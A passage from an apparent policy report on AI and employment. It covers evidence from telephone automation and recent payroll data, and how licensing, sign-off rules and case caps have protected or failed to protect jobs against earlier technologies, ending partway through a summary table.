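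Ten years later, operators from the converted cities were 8 percentage points less likely to still have that job, a fall of about a third. Those over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to be working. The women who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. These effects are averages over all the operators, many of whom would have left paid work within ten years anyway. Operating was one of the few jobs a woman could make into a career, so the women who had planned to do that lost much more than the average.

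A government survey from the time found a similar pattern. Of 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities, 51 had work a year later, 18 of them back with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between and then earned less than before.

The next generation did much better. Young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as young women before it. Automation had removed about 1.5% of young working women's jobs, and growth in secretarial and restaurant work made up for most of the loss. Women in their early twenties mostly went into secretarial jobs that paid about the same, while teenagers more often became waitresses on lower pay. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that the newcomers pushed other workers out of these jobs or lowered wages, though their wage data are too rough to rule out a fall of 10%.

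So crowding was not a serious problem for young women entering work, even though one of their biggest employers had all but stopped hiring them. This seems to be because demand for their labour was growing. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as employers finding new uses for workers who had become available. Where demand was weak, as in cities hit hard by the Depression or dominated by manufacturing, job losses outweighed the new jobs. Crowding in France was also worst in a slump.

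The economy adjusted mostly because newcomers chose other jobs, not because experienced operators found good ones. Retraining programmes exist for people like those operators, who have put years into one occupation and have the most to lose. Nobody ran a large retraining programme for them, so it's hard to say how much one would have helped. Offices were hiring, so retrained operators would at least have had jobs to apply for. Workers displaced by AI may not have that option, since secretaries and office clerks are among the workers AI is expected to affect.

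### What AI has done to jobs so far

If AI were already shrinking whole occupations, payroll records should show it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed monthly records from the payroll company ADP for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers and found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment at the firms in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4%.

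Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). This gap has grown from 15% in the data up to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Employers are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young people's employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and is flat or rising where people mainly use it as an aid.

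Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts and don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. When they compared only occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 points to 9. Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT existed, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in the ADP data. But the pattern held when they left out technology firms and accounted for rising interest rates, the main rival explanation.

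Other researchers have reached different conclusions, and Brookings judges the evidence inconclusive. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job adverts in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT, and attribute the fall to interest rates. The Brookings review came out before the August 2026 update to the payroll study, in which the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Interest rates are therefore a less convincing explanation than before, though education could still account for much of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed college graduates in California.

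The payroll pattern is a problem for retraining even without mass unemployment. A programme for laid-off workers doesn't help graduates who were never hired. People who change occupation usually have to start near the bottom of the new one. If employers are cutting entry-level jobs, a 45-year-old who retrains for an AI-exposed occupation may be competing with recent graduates for fewer openings. The payroll study groups workers by age, not by time in the occupation, so it can't confirm that older career changers face this problem.

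*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimates how well people in 356 occupations could cope with losing their jobs. The estimates consider savings, age, the number of jobs nearby and how easily a worker's skills transfer, according to Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median for ability to cope. The other 10.6 million are in occupations with lower scores.

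This is better news than exposure figures alone suggest, but it doesn't necessarily mean that 26.5 million people could retrain. Savings help someone get through a year without work, but they don't create a job at the end of it. Transferable skills help less when many other people are trying to move with the same ones. An accountant can move into financial analysis fairly easily today, but not if AI is cutting jobs in both fields and thousands of other accountants are trying to make the same move.

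Brookings notes that office and clerical jobs are spread across the country, so someone who loses one may find other work nearby, unlike factory workers in towns that depended on a single industry. That helps as long as local losses are limited to a few occupations. If offices everywhere cut clerical staff at the same time, moving to another city won't help.

### If AI can do the new jobs too

Whenever workers have recovered from automation, there was work left for people to do. Weavers still tended the looms, and young women who might have become telephone operators became typists instead. Economists expect new jobs to appear because cheaper production leaves customers with money to spend on other things and because employers find new uses for people. Neither helps workers if AI can also do the new work. Demand would still grow, but employers could meet it by buying more computing power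 instead of hiring.

People might still find paid work even if AI could do their jobs, because computing power is limited and may be more valuable elsewhere. But the cost of using AI for the same work would limit their wages. If AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for 50 cents, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than that. Training someone to be a better bookkeeper, or to do another job that AI can also do cheaply, wouldn't change this much, so income support would matter far more than courses.

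Amodei comes closest to predicting this among the people in this debate. OpenAI has long said that it aims to build systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but that is a goal rather than a forecast, and it doesn't cover all work. The worry dates back at least to the early 1980s, when the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, whose place in farming and transport shrank once tractors and lorries arrived, however well fed or trained they were.

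Bessen thought in 2016 that AI was unlikely to fully automate more than a few occupations in the near future, but that is less reassuring now that AI can write software and draft contracts. Nothing in the payroll data looks like widespread full automation yet. Even without it, retraining would struggle if AI spread to the new jobs faster than people could learn them. Whether AI will spread that fast is probably the most important question about retraining, and there isn't enough data yet to answer it.

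Some work might stay with people even if AI could do all of it. Customers may prefer a human nurse or teacher and be willing to pay for one. In other jobs, customers might be happy with a machine, but the law requires a person.

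## How a licence can keep a machine out of a job, and where it fails to

Most of the rules that protect human work control who may do a task, who must approve it or who is liable if it goes wrong. Laws rarely require a business to employ a certain number of people, so a business can obey these rules and still have software do most of the work. A licence can therefore reserve a task for people without keeping many of them employed.

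### The rules that protect human work

A reserved title restricts only who may use a name. In Britain, only people on an official register may trade as architects, but anyone may design a building. Software can legally draw up plans for a house as long as nobody sells it as an architect, so the title helps its holders only if clients care about it.

A reserved act gives much stronger protection. Rinehart's *Human-by-Law* (2026) calls it the strongest form of exclusion because a machine can't qualify for a licence on its own. The rule can also stop unlicensed people from using new machines to enter the occupation. North Carolina requires a surveying licence to make maps and models with drones, and a federal court upheld the restriction. But a licensed surveyor can still use a drone and spend far fewer hours on each site.

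A sign-off rule lets the machine do more of the work. A doctor must make the final diagnosis, Rinehart notes, even if an AI system summarised all the evidence. The wording of the rule determines how much work is left for the doctor. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, sorts recent American bills by how much they require of the human. The weakest require only some "human involvement". Others give workers the right to reject or override the software, or make reviewers gather their own evidence, and a few list tasks that software may not perform at all. Some bills excuse a business from disclosing its use of AI if any person has reviewed the document, so Khan warns that even a cursory review can become a loophole.

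A health insurer's payment rules may cover a consultation only if a licensed clinician provides it, so a company may be free to offer a machine's service but unable to bill the insurer for it. This protects clinicians best when the alternative is expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient pays $30 for a session with a therapist and the insurer pays the rest. A rival the insurer doesn't cover will struggle to compete if it charges $150, but an app that costs $20 a month won't.

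Personal liability makes a named person answer for the result, as when company officers certify their firm's regulatory filings. It doesn't forbid anything, but it gives that person a reason to check the work or pay someone else to check it.

Limits on how much one person may supervise protect the number of jobs more directly. According to ICAI's *FAQs on Ceiling for UDIN Generation under Tax Audit*, each member of India's accountancy institute has been limited to 60 tax audits a year since April 2026. Minimum staffing rules have a similar effect. Rinehart gives the example of American freight trains, which must carry two crew members, while European countries have gone to one. Rhode Island requires grocery stores to staff one ordinary checkout for every three self-checkouts.

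The protection argument depends most on supervision limits and staffing rules, because they tie the number of workers to the amount of work. States have been reluctant to add more. The governors of California and Colorado vetoed bills that would have required human drivers in commercial delivery vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive*, and few bills about job loss passed state legislatures.

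### How many jobs a sign-off rule saves

Suppose 100 licensed practitioners each handle 1,000 cases a year and spend two hours on each, or 2,000 hours a year. (All figures here are invented.) AI then takes over the research and drafting, but a licensed person must still check and sign every case, which takes 24 minutes. Each practitioner can now handle 5,000 cases a year, so 20 people can do what used to take 100. The other 80 lose their jobs without anyone breaking the licensing law.

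Cheaper service may bring in more clients. If demand rises to two and a half times its current level, the work needs 50 people. Demand would have to rise fivefold for all 100 to keep their jobs.

A cap on cases can save jobs even if demand doesn't grow. If each person may sign no more than 2,000 cases a year, the original 100,000 cases need at least 50 signers.

| Situation | Cases a year | Most cases one person can sign | People needed |
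|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI, same demand | 100,000 | 5,000 | 20 |
| AI, demand up two and a half times | 250,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| AI, same demand, cap of 2,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 50 |
| AI, demand up two and a half times, cap of 2,000 | 250,000 | 2,000 | 125 |

The last row, where the occupation ends up larger than before, is unlikely. A cap makes each case more expensive, because the fees from 2,000 cases have to support a signer who could have handled 5,000, so demand would grow less than without the cap. A cap also protects the number of jobs better than the hours in each. With 2,000 cases at 24 minutes each, a signer has only 800 hours of checking a year, and an employer might offer a part-time job.

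The result depends heavily on the 24 minutes allowed for each check, which licensing law seldom fixes. If the check took an hour, the original cases would need 50 people. If employers cut it to six minutes, five people could sign all of them, at about 80 a day each. Checks that short are probably worth little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that human approval of every decision turns into rubber-stamping when there are many cases. It also describes research in which a computer-generated score did not make people's decisions more accurate, because they anchored on the number. The European Union's AI Act requires overseers to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but it sets no minimum time for each case.

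### What two recessions show

The most direct evidence that licences protect jobs comes from recessions. *Licensure as a Credential* (Blair and Chung, 2024, revised September 2025) compared how much unemployment rose among licensed and unlicensed Americans in the Great Recession and the COVID-19 recession. It used more than three million monthly survey responses for each recession, from roughly two years before it began to two years after.

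Licensed workers differ from other workers in ways that also affect their chances of losing a job. Before the pandemic, 57% of licensed workers had a college degree, against 34% of unlicensed workers. To separate the effect of the licence from these differences, Blair and Chung used the variation between states in which occupations need one. Someone who remodels a bathroom, for example, needs a licence in Massachusetts but not in neighbouring New Hampshire. In the most demanding version of the pandemic analysis, they compared workers in the same occupation across states and adjusted for education, union membership, regional trends and ability. They adjusted for ability using the share of workers in each occupation and state who had taken advanced maths, English and science courses at school. They also left out 22 occupations, such as nursing and law, that every state licenses.

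Unemployment among unlicensed workers rose from 4.3% before the pandemic to an average of 6.5% afterwards. Among licensed workers it rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, an increase about 1 percentage point smaller. After all adjustments, licensing accounted for 0.82 points of the difference. The equivalent figure for the Great Recession was 1.11 points, though Blair and Chung had less detailed licence data for those years.

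Several other results suggest that the licence itself made the difference. Licensed workers were laid off less often but were no less likely to quit. The protection was strongest where employers cut the most jobs. During the pandemic, Blair and Chung found protection in the states that ordered a lockdown but none in the other eight. When they treated each recession as if it had started a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected.

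The pandemic figure depends partly on how licensing is defined. Blair and Chung also tried counting everyone in an occupation in a given state as licensed if more than half of them reported needing a licence. The simple before-and-after comparison then gave a gap of only 0.4 points, about half of the main estimate. The comparison between lockdown states and other states hardly changed.

For anyone thinking about AI, the reason for the effect matters more than its size. The paper's first version, *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Job Loss During Recessions?*, explained it by the fact that licensing law lets workers substitute for each other in only one direction. A clinic short of patients can ask a nurse to answer the phones, but it can't ask the receptionist to do the nurse's job. The 2025 revision instead attributes the protection to "rehiring frictions". Employers who lay off licensed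 workers may struggle to replace them when business recovers, so they have a reason to keep them.

One of Blair and Chung's own tests counts against the substitution explanation. If employers were giving unlicensed workers' tasks to licensed ones, unlicensed workers should have suffered most in the states and industries with many licence holders. Blair and Chung found no sign of this in either recession. Averages for whole industries could hide some substitution within firms, but the rehiring explanation fits the results better.

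Neither explanation applies well to AI, because a recession is a temporary fall in demand. An employer who keeps a nurse through a bad year expects to need that nurse later. If AI has permanently cut the time each case takes, the employer has no reason to expect that need to return. Even in the COVID-19 recession, when business recovered quickly, the licence's protection faded after about 15 months. It lasted at least 51 months after the Great Recession, but that slump was much longer.

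The substitution explanation has a different problem. Licensing law keeps out the cheaper, unlicensed people who would compete with a licence holder in a recession, but it doesn't stop another licence holder from taking the work when AI lets them sign five times as many cases.

Other research on licences and unemployment is mixed. *Occupational Licensing Regulations and Unemployment During the Great Recession* found that unemployment rose more in counties whose states had severe licensing requirements. That may not contradict Blair and Chung, since licences could protect their holders and still make it harder for everyone else to find work. The housing crash may also explain part of the difference, because Nevada and Arizona, which license many low-paid occupations, were among the states it hit hardest. *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Fluidity* found that licensed workers were only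 3% less likely than others to become unemployed in the following year but 24% less likely to switch occupations. If AI shrinks their occupation, they could have little protection from unemployment and be slow to move to other work.

### Ways round a licence

Licensing law mostly governs what people do for others and usually leaves them free to do the same things for themselves. Anyone may prepare their own tax return or write their own will, and many people pay a professional only because they don't know how, which they can now learn from a chatbot. If 30% of the clients in the example above did the work themselves, 70,000 cases would remain and 14 signers could cover them. American courts and legislatures are still working out whether a chatbot's owner is then practising without a licence.

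Self-service doesn't work where someone else relies on the licensed person's signature. A company can't audit itself to satisfy its investors, and a patient can't write a prescription that a pharmacist will fill. Rinehart similarly argues that a superintelligent lawyer is of little use when a human lawyer has to file the motion in court. But this is true mainly of companies, because American courts generally let individuals represent themselves. People with small claims could use AI instead of hiring a lawyer.

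Another way round a licence is for one licensed person to sign off many cases. A cap may not prevent this, as India's limit on tax audits shows. Before the 2026 change, partners in a firm could use each other's allowances of 60 audits a year, so a firm with four partners could take on 240 audits and one partner could sign more than 60 of them, according to Rediff's *ICAI Limits Tax Audits to 60 Annually from 2026*. The limit now applies to each person.

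The institute also raised the cap itself from 45 to 60 in 2014, partly because information technology had made accountants more capable, according to ABCAUS's *ICAI limits tax audit assignments*. If every accountant had been working at the limit, that change would have cut the number of signers needed by a quarter. AI gives the institute a much better reason to raise the cap again. But the institute is the accountants' professional body as well as their regulator, so it also has reasons to refuse.

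Employers can also move tasks outside the licence. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) describes this in accountancy. AI tools increasingly read invoices, reconcile bank statements, sort ledger entries and fill in sales tax returns, leaving accountants largely to check and sign the filings. The law still requires a person to sign a statutory audit, but accountants and their staff used to spend much of their time on bookkeeping, which the law never reserved for them.

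Much then depends on who draws the line between licensed and unlicensed work. A software company will prefer to call its product decision support, while the profession will prefer to call it diagnosis. North Carolina's drone operators lost a similar dispute. A 2026 bill in Illinois would settle the question for nursing by naming tasks that AI may not perform, including triage and care plans. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise*, the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth argues that licensing boards are slow to adapt to technology. A slow board can keep a machine out for years under an old definition, but it can also fail to notice that practitioners have handed most of a licensed task to software.

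### Whether accountability keeps people in their jobs

Some people expect humans to keep certain jobs because someone has to answer for mistakes, and a machine can't pay damages, lose its licence or go to prison. The Open University's *'Sue me, please'* calls this human advantage an "accountability dividend". A customer suing a human tradesperson has a name and address for the claim form, but one harmed by an AI system might spend years working out which company in a global supply chain was to blame. A forum post, *Modeling AI-driven occupational change over the next 10 years and beyond*, goes further and suggests that jobs built on personal accountability might grow faster even if powerful AI arrives within a decade.

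Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, tried to measure how far liability holds back automation. They had four language models score 2,087 work activities on how well AI could do them and how much harm a mistake would cause. Their formula gives an activity an automation score of at most 0.3 if a mistake could bring a serious lawsuit, and zero if it could injure or kill someone. Data scientists came out highly exposed, at about 0.70, while physical trades and high-stakes caretaking looked safe. But this result largely follows from the formula, which assumes that firms will never automate an activity where a mistake could hurt someone. That assumption is too strong, since driverless taxis already carry passengers.

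Gao and Huang provide better but limited evidence from a panel of 31 experts, who rated the risk of 100 of the activities from 1 to 5. Where the language models disagreed, the experts in law and management gave an average rating of 2.86, compared with the models' 2.51. Where the models agreed, the same experts rated the risk slightly lower than the models did. So people who are used to answering for mistakes may be a little more cautious in unclear cases, but these ratings are opinions about risk, not hiring decisions.

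The accountability argument has a weakness, because the person who answers for a mistake need not be the person who did the work. Doctors already carry insurance that pays for their errors, and a company could insure its software in the same way. Current law can also make it hard for a customer to find someone to sue, but legislators could fix that by making the seller pay. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a focus group of software architects agreed that a human must always be accountable, but one doubted that people would accept a single person answering for a huge system. That participant saw two alternatives. Either the company that supplies the AI compensates people for the damage, or the business employs enough staff to oversee the system properly. The first option needs hardly any human overseers, while the second could need many.

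Accountability also loses much of its value when the person has no real control. Shabad (2026), in *The three-year test*, argues that people can answer for a decision only if they understood it and could have chosen differently, and that accountability is otherwise ceremonial. Khan cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a worker in that position, a "moral crumple zone", because the worker absorbs the blame when the system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An employer may find such workers useful but needs very few of them. A California bill would protect health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm, which would be fairer to them but would also remove one reason to keep them involved.

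### What a licence certifies when AI does the work

A licence has traditionally meant that its holder could do the work. If AI drafts the diagnosis or the audit opinion, the signature could mean that the holder could have done the work themselves, that they checked it carefully, or only that they will take the blame. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that licensing systems have no way to tell these apart. The law still requires a licensed physician to prescribe and a licensed engineer to sign off on a bridge, but it doesn't account for how much of the work a machine did.

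Lovén also expects licensing to hold prices up while the cost of the work falls sharply. If clients in the earlier example pay $200 a case, each of the 100 practitioners brings in $200,000 a year. If the fee stayed the same after AI arrived, each of the 20 remaining signers would bring in $1 million. Economists call such extra income a rent, and Lovén thinks rents this large would be politically unstable.

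They would probably be economically unstable too, because the other 80 practitioners still have their licences and could offer to do the work for less. A shortage of licence holders can't keep the fee high once each of them can handle five times as many cases. A cap on cases or a fixed scale of fees could keep it high, but clients would then have less reason to buy more of the service. So rules that save jobs by limiting each signer's output also suppress the extra demand that might have saved some of those jobs.

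Lovén proposes changing what the licence certifies. One option is a narrower credential for a particular AI-assisted procedure, as pilots need a separate rating for certain types of aircraft. Another is to make licence holders strictly liable for whatever they sign, so they would pay for a harmful error even if they had been careful. A third is to have auditors check the whole procedure instead of the practitioner.

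These options would affect employment very differently. Strict liability would give signers a strong reason to slow down, and if the check in the example took an hour instead of 24 minutes, the work would need 50 people instead of 20. Auditing the procedure could reduce the number of people needed, because a few specialists might approve a system that then handles thousands of cases without individual signatures.

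Any system that relies on people to check AI's work needs a supply of people who know how. Most learned by doing the work themselves, as Marks did in public accounting. If AI does the junior work and firms hire fewer beginners, fewer people will get the experience they need to qualify.

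## Licensed occupations and earlier technologies

Licensed workers faced new machines long before generative AI, and their licensing boards often tried to block the machines. In the best-documented American cases, the boards usually lost or settled. Most of the restrictions that have lasted are ones that a legislature wrote to address a particular technology.

### Why licences spread

Licences spread partly to protect customers and partly to protect the people who already hold them. Carollo and colleagues gauged the risk to customers by scoring occupations on how serious a worker's mistakes could be, how complex the tasks are and how closely the worker deals with the public. These scores account for nearly half of the variation between occupations in how many workers hold a licence. Every state licenses surgeons, who score very high on all three measures, but every state also licenses barbers,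 who score low on risk and complexity.

To measure the incumbents' influence, the researchers collected the founding dates of state professional associations in nine large occupations, including accountants, dentists, lawyers and real estate brokers. The associations started in different years in different states, so the researchers could see what changed once a state had one. Within five years of an association's founding, the chance that the state regulated the occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points. Founding a national association made no clear difference. The state associations may have had less influence than the timing suggests, because practitioners might organise when they already expect a law to pass. But practitioners had good reason to want a law, since most licensing laws exempt those already working from at least some of the new requirements.

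New technology creates occupations as well as threatening them, and states often license the new ones eventually. Roughly 60% of the changes in occupational regulation over the past 30 years applied to occupations that did not exist in 1950. States usually passed these laws long after the occupations appeared, so any new jobs that AI creates will probably be unlicensed for years.

Carollo and colleagues found that states permanently repealed fewer than 5% of their licensing rules, and that legislatures voted directly for only a fraction of those repeals. Many of the repeals came after the occupation had practically vanished, as with horseshoers, ore assayers and watchmakers. Licensing kept unlicensed people from shoeing horses, but demand for horseshoers still fell as customers bought cars. The long life of licensing laws is therefore weak evidence for the argument that licensing protects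 jobs.

### Guilds and new machines

Before modern licensing, European guilds decided who could practise a craft in a town, and historians disagree about whether they held back inventions. In a 1998 article on craft guilds and apprenticeship, S. R. Epstein argued that on balance they helped, because they enforced apprenticeships, which gave masters a reason to teach, and because trained workers carried techniques between towns. Sheilagh Ogilvie, author of *The European Guilds* (2019), argues that people learned crafts well without guilds, including women whom the guilds excluded. She says guilds accepted inventions that helped their members and fought those that threatened their incomes.

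The two historians are closer on labour-saving machines than on guilds in general, because Epstein accepted that poorer masters had reason to oppose such machines. One example is the ribbon loom, which let one person weave many ribbons at once. Cologne banned it in 1676, and the Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout the Empire in 1685. A further ban in 1719 suggests that weavers had been ignoring the earlier one. Basel, outside the Empire, allowed the loom and became a centre of the ribbon trade.

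Ribbon makers could lose their customers to another town because ribbon is easy to transport. A state licence protects a barber better, since few people will travel far for a haircut. Legal documents are more like ribbon, because anyone can download one from another state.

### Software that drafts legal documents

In the 1990s, Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program with legal forms, such as wills and contracts, and instructions for completing them. The Texas committee that enforces the rules against unauthorised practice of law sued the company. It had six lawyers and three lay members, according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*. In January 1999 a federal judge banned the program's sale in Texas, ruling that selling it was practising law because the state's definition covered preparing a will or contract. A Texas court had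 ruled the same way in 1992 about a printed manual on wills.

The Texas legislature was already considering a bill to exempt self-help materials. The House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999) sets out the arguments. Supporters said that there were no documented consumer complaints about such products, and that six other states, including New York and Florida, had similar exemptions. Opponents warned about "cyber lawyers", videos of lawyers or actors who could question users and give opinions on their particular problem. That description fits today's chatbots better than the software of 1999. Opponents also argued that people harmed by a program, unlike those harmed by a bad lawyer, could not complain to the State Bar.

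Nobody testified against the bill in committee. It became law that spring, with the condition that a product must state clearly that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. In June the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court, lifted the ban in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999). The committee's earlier win in court had kept the program out of Texas for about five months.

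LegalZoom, whose website turns a customer's answers into a legal document, had a much longer fight in North Carolina. The State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, cleared the company to operate in 2003 but began challenging it in 2008, according to the ABA Journal. LegalZoom sued in 2011. Its position improved in 2015, when the US Supreme Court ruled against the state's dental board, which had tried to stop people who weren't dentists from whitening teeth. The ruling meant that a board run by members of the occupation it regulates could face a competition lawsuit unless the state actively supervised it, and LegalZoom soon filed one against the State Bar.

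The two sides settled that October. The North Carolina Superior Court's *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. North Carolina State Bar* (2015) required a lawyer licensed in the state to review every blank template. It also required LegalZoom to tell customers that its forms were no substitute for a lawyer, and barred the company from disclaiming liability for mistakes. In 2016 the legislature wrote these terms into law for all such websites. The statute, which appears in the North Carolina State Bar's *Excerpts from the North Carolina General Statutes* (2017), requires each company to register and pay a fee of up to $100, and forbids the State Bar to refuse registration.

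The template rule requires lawyers to sign off, but it needs very few of them. If a lawyer spent ten hours checking a template that 10,000 customers used (both figures are invented), that would be 3.6 seconds of the lawyer's time per customer. LegalZoom (2015) announced that the settlement required no material changes to its business. A company has reason to say this after a settlement, but it seems about right.

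Losing these fights did not obviously hurt lawyers. The United States had about 1 million lawyers in 2000 and about 1.3 million by the early 2020s, although document software was legal nearly everywhere. Many people who bought a cheap will would probably never have hired a lawyer. AI may affect lawyers' jobs differently because it can answer questions about the customer's own situation, while the software only filled in forms.

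### Maps made without surveyors

Land surveyors' boards have challenged mapping companies in several states, and two of the disputes ended in opposite ways. Vizaline, a Mississippi company, used public property records to draw boundary lines on satellite photos and sold them to banks that wanted to understand the land they had lent against. The state's board for engineers and surveyors sued in 2017 to shut the business down and take its profits. Vizaline sued back, arguing that the First Amendment protected its right to create and sell information.

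A trial judge dismissed that claim, but the federal appeals court for the region revived it in 2020. The appeals court held only that licensing rules are not exempt from free-speech review, and left open whether Vizaline would win (Justia, *Vizaline, LLC v. Tracy*, 2020). The board settled that December and agreed that drawing lines from deeds onto satellite images is not surveying, according to the Institute for Justice's *Innovative Mississippi Analytics Firm Free to Expand Its Business* (2020). The Institute for Justice campaigns against licensing and represented Vizaline, so its account is one-sided, but it gives specific terms.

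In North Carolina, Michael Jones, a self-taught drone pilot, offered to stitch aerial photos into maps with measurable data. Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rejects NC drone company owner's licensing dispute* recounts that the surveyors' board began investigating in 2018. Jones added a disclaimer to his website, but the board warned him in 2019 that he was still breaking the law. He stopped offering the maps and sued in 2021. A federal appeals court ruled for the board in 2024, holding that the licensing law mainly regulates professional conduct and affects speech only incidentally, and that the state may protect landowners and customers from bad measurements. Jones may still take aerial photos but may not sell the measurements. Law360's *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Andrew Ritter* reports that the Supreme Court refused his appeal on 20 April 2026.

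Jones's lawyers argued that federal courts had applied three different standards to surveyors' licences in five years. The state denied this. The two outcomes probably differ partly because Vizaline redrew boundaries from existing records, while Jones would have produced new measurements.

The board's win kept out an unlicensed competitor, but licensed surveyors may still use drones. Jones told a reporter that a drone could collect in ten minutes what takes a crew several hours.

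### Eye tests at home and doctors on the phone

South Carolina kept out an online eye test, but it needed a new law to do so. A Chicago company called Opternative (now Visibly) offered the test, which people could take at home with a computer and a phone. The test was free, but for $35 the company would send the results to an eye doctor licensed in the customer's state, who decided whether to write a prescription for glasses or contact lenses. The service already complied with the licensing rules because a licensed doctor signed each prescription.

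In 2016 South Carolina's optometrists, who examine eyes and often sell glasses, lobbied successfully for a law that forbids prescriptions based solely on automated equipment. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed it, saying it would "stifle competition for the benefit of a single industry". Legislators overrode the veto by 98 votes to 1 in the House and 39 to 3 in the Senate, according to FindLaw's *Opternative, Inc. v. South Carolina Board of Medical Examiners*. Opternative left the state and sued.

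The state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2026. The company had to show that the law had no conceivable public benefit. Two eye specialists testified that an in-person examination can find glaucoma, diabetes and corneal damage that an automated test would miss. The court acknowledged that parts of their evidence weighed against the law, but said there was enough evidence to show a legitimate interest in public health. It also said it was confident that legislators would keep the law under review as AI develops.

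The eye professions disagreed about online exams. *SC Supreme Court upholds ban of online eye exams* (Holdman, 2026) quotes Kurt Heitman of the state's ophthalmologists, the medical doctors who treat eye disease. He saw no need for young, healthy patients to come in every year and suspected that opponents of the online test were protecting their revenue. The test was in use in 35 other states when the court ruled.

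The Texas Medical Board had a similar dispute over telemedicine. In 2011 it threatened to discipline doctors working for Teladoc, which connects patients with doctors by phone or video, for prescribing to people they had not met. Teladoc sued and won because the board was enforcing a requirement it had never properly published, according to JD Supra. The board then wrote an explicit rule requiring an in-person examination first, with exceptions for mental health care and for patients at a health facility with another professional present.

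Teladoc sued again in 2015, this time under competition law, and a federal judge suspended the rule days before it was due to take effect. More than a dozen lobbyists had failed to persuade the legislature to intervene that year, according to the Texas Tribune. Most of the board's members were physicians, which exposed it to the same kind of lawsuit as North Carolina's dentists. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department supported Teladoc in 2016. In 2017 legislators removed the requirement that patients first meet a doctor in person, and Teladoc dropped its case. Texas was the last state to remove such a requirement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Teladoc drops lawsuit against Texas Medical Board following amended telemedicine regulations*.

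The pandemic pushed boards further toward accepting remote care, because patients suddenly needed it and the boards could no longer dismiss it as unsafe. Allensworth, the law professor, told Marketplace that a doctor generally still needs a licence in the patient's state. Teladoc and other telemedicine services did not replace doctors, since a doctor handled every consultation. The Texas rule mainly protected local practices from distant competitors.

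### Court reporters and recording machines

California's court reporters, who take down every word of a hearing on a shorthand machine, have held off the sound recorder, a much older technology than AI. They need a state licence, but a separate statute limits electronic recording to smaller civil cases and minor criminal ones, and allows it only if no reporter is available. Federal judges have been able to choose recording since the 1980s.

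The statute has protected reporters' jobs, but California courts have struggled for years to fill them. By its own count, the Los Angeles court has held hundreds of thousands of hearings without a word-for-word record since the start of 2023, including in divorce and probate cases. People who lose such a case have trouble appealing because they can't show what happened. In September 2024 the court's presiding judge authorised recording despite the statute when a person's fundamental rights were at stake and no reporter was available.

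Court reporting is another occupation that may not need a licence. Tennessee licenses court reporters, but Allensworth argued in an interview for the Hoover Institution (2026) that certification would be enough, because courts and lawyers hire reporters regularly and can judge their work. The interviewer, Steven Davis, would keep licences for emergency medical technicians, because someone having a heart attack can't shop around for an ambulance crew.

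### Train crews and petrol pumps

In the early twentieth century, many American states passed "full-crew" laws setting minimum crew sizes for trains, and unions negotiated similar terms. Steam locomotives needed a fireman to tend the fire. Railways kept employing firemen on diesel locomotives, which had no fire, until an arbitration ruling in 1963 let them phase out most of those posts. Freight crews continued to shrink, from about five people to two, mostly through agreements with the unions. The federal regulator made two the general minimum in 2024, after most of the jobs had gone.

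Bans on self-service petrol have lasted longer. New Jersey has required attendants to pump petrol since 1949, and polls have found that most residents prefer this. Oregon banned self-service in 1951 and allowed it statewide only in 2023. Stations in Oregon's more populous counties must still offer as many attended pumps as self-service ones. Elsewhere, stations switched to self-service mostly between the 1970s and the 1990s. The economists Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek found in census records from that period that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than similar full-service stations.

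New Jersey's ban on self-service gas may have survived because it costs each driver very little. A similar rule for accountants or lawyers would cost each customer far more.

### How the cases turned out

| Outcome | Technology and place | Who restricted it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Online eye tests, South Carolina | Legislature | Banned since 2016; court upheld the ban in 2026 |
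| Blocked | Drone maps by unlicensed operators, North Carolina | Surveyors' board | Court upheld the restriction in 2024; licensed surveyors may use drones |
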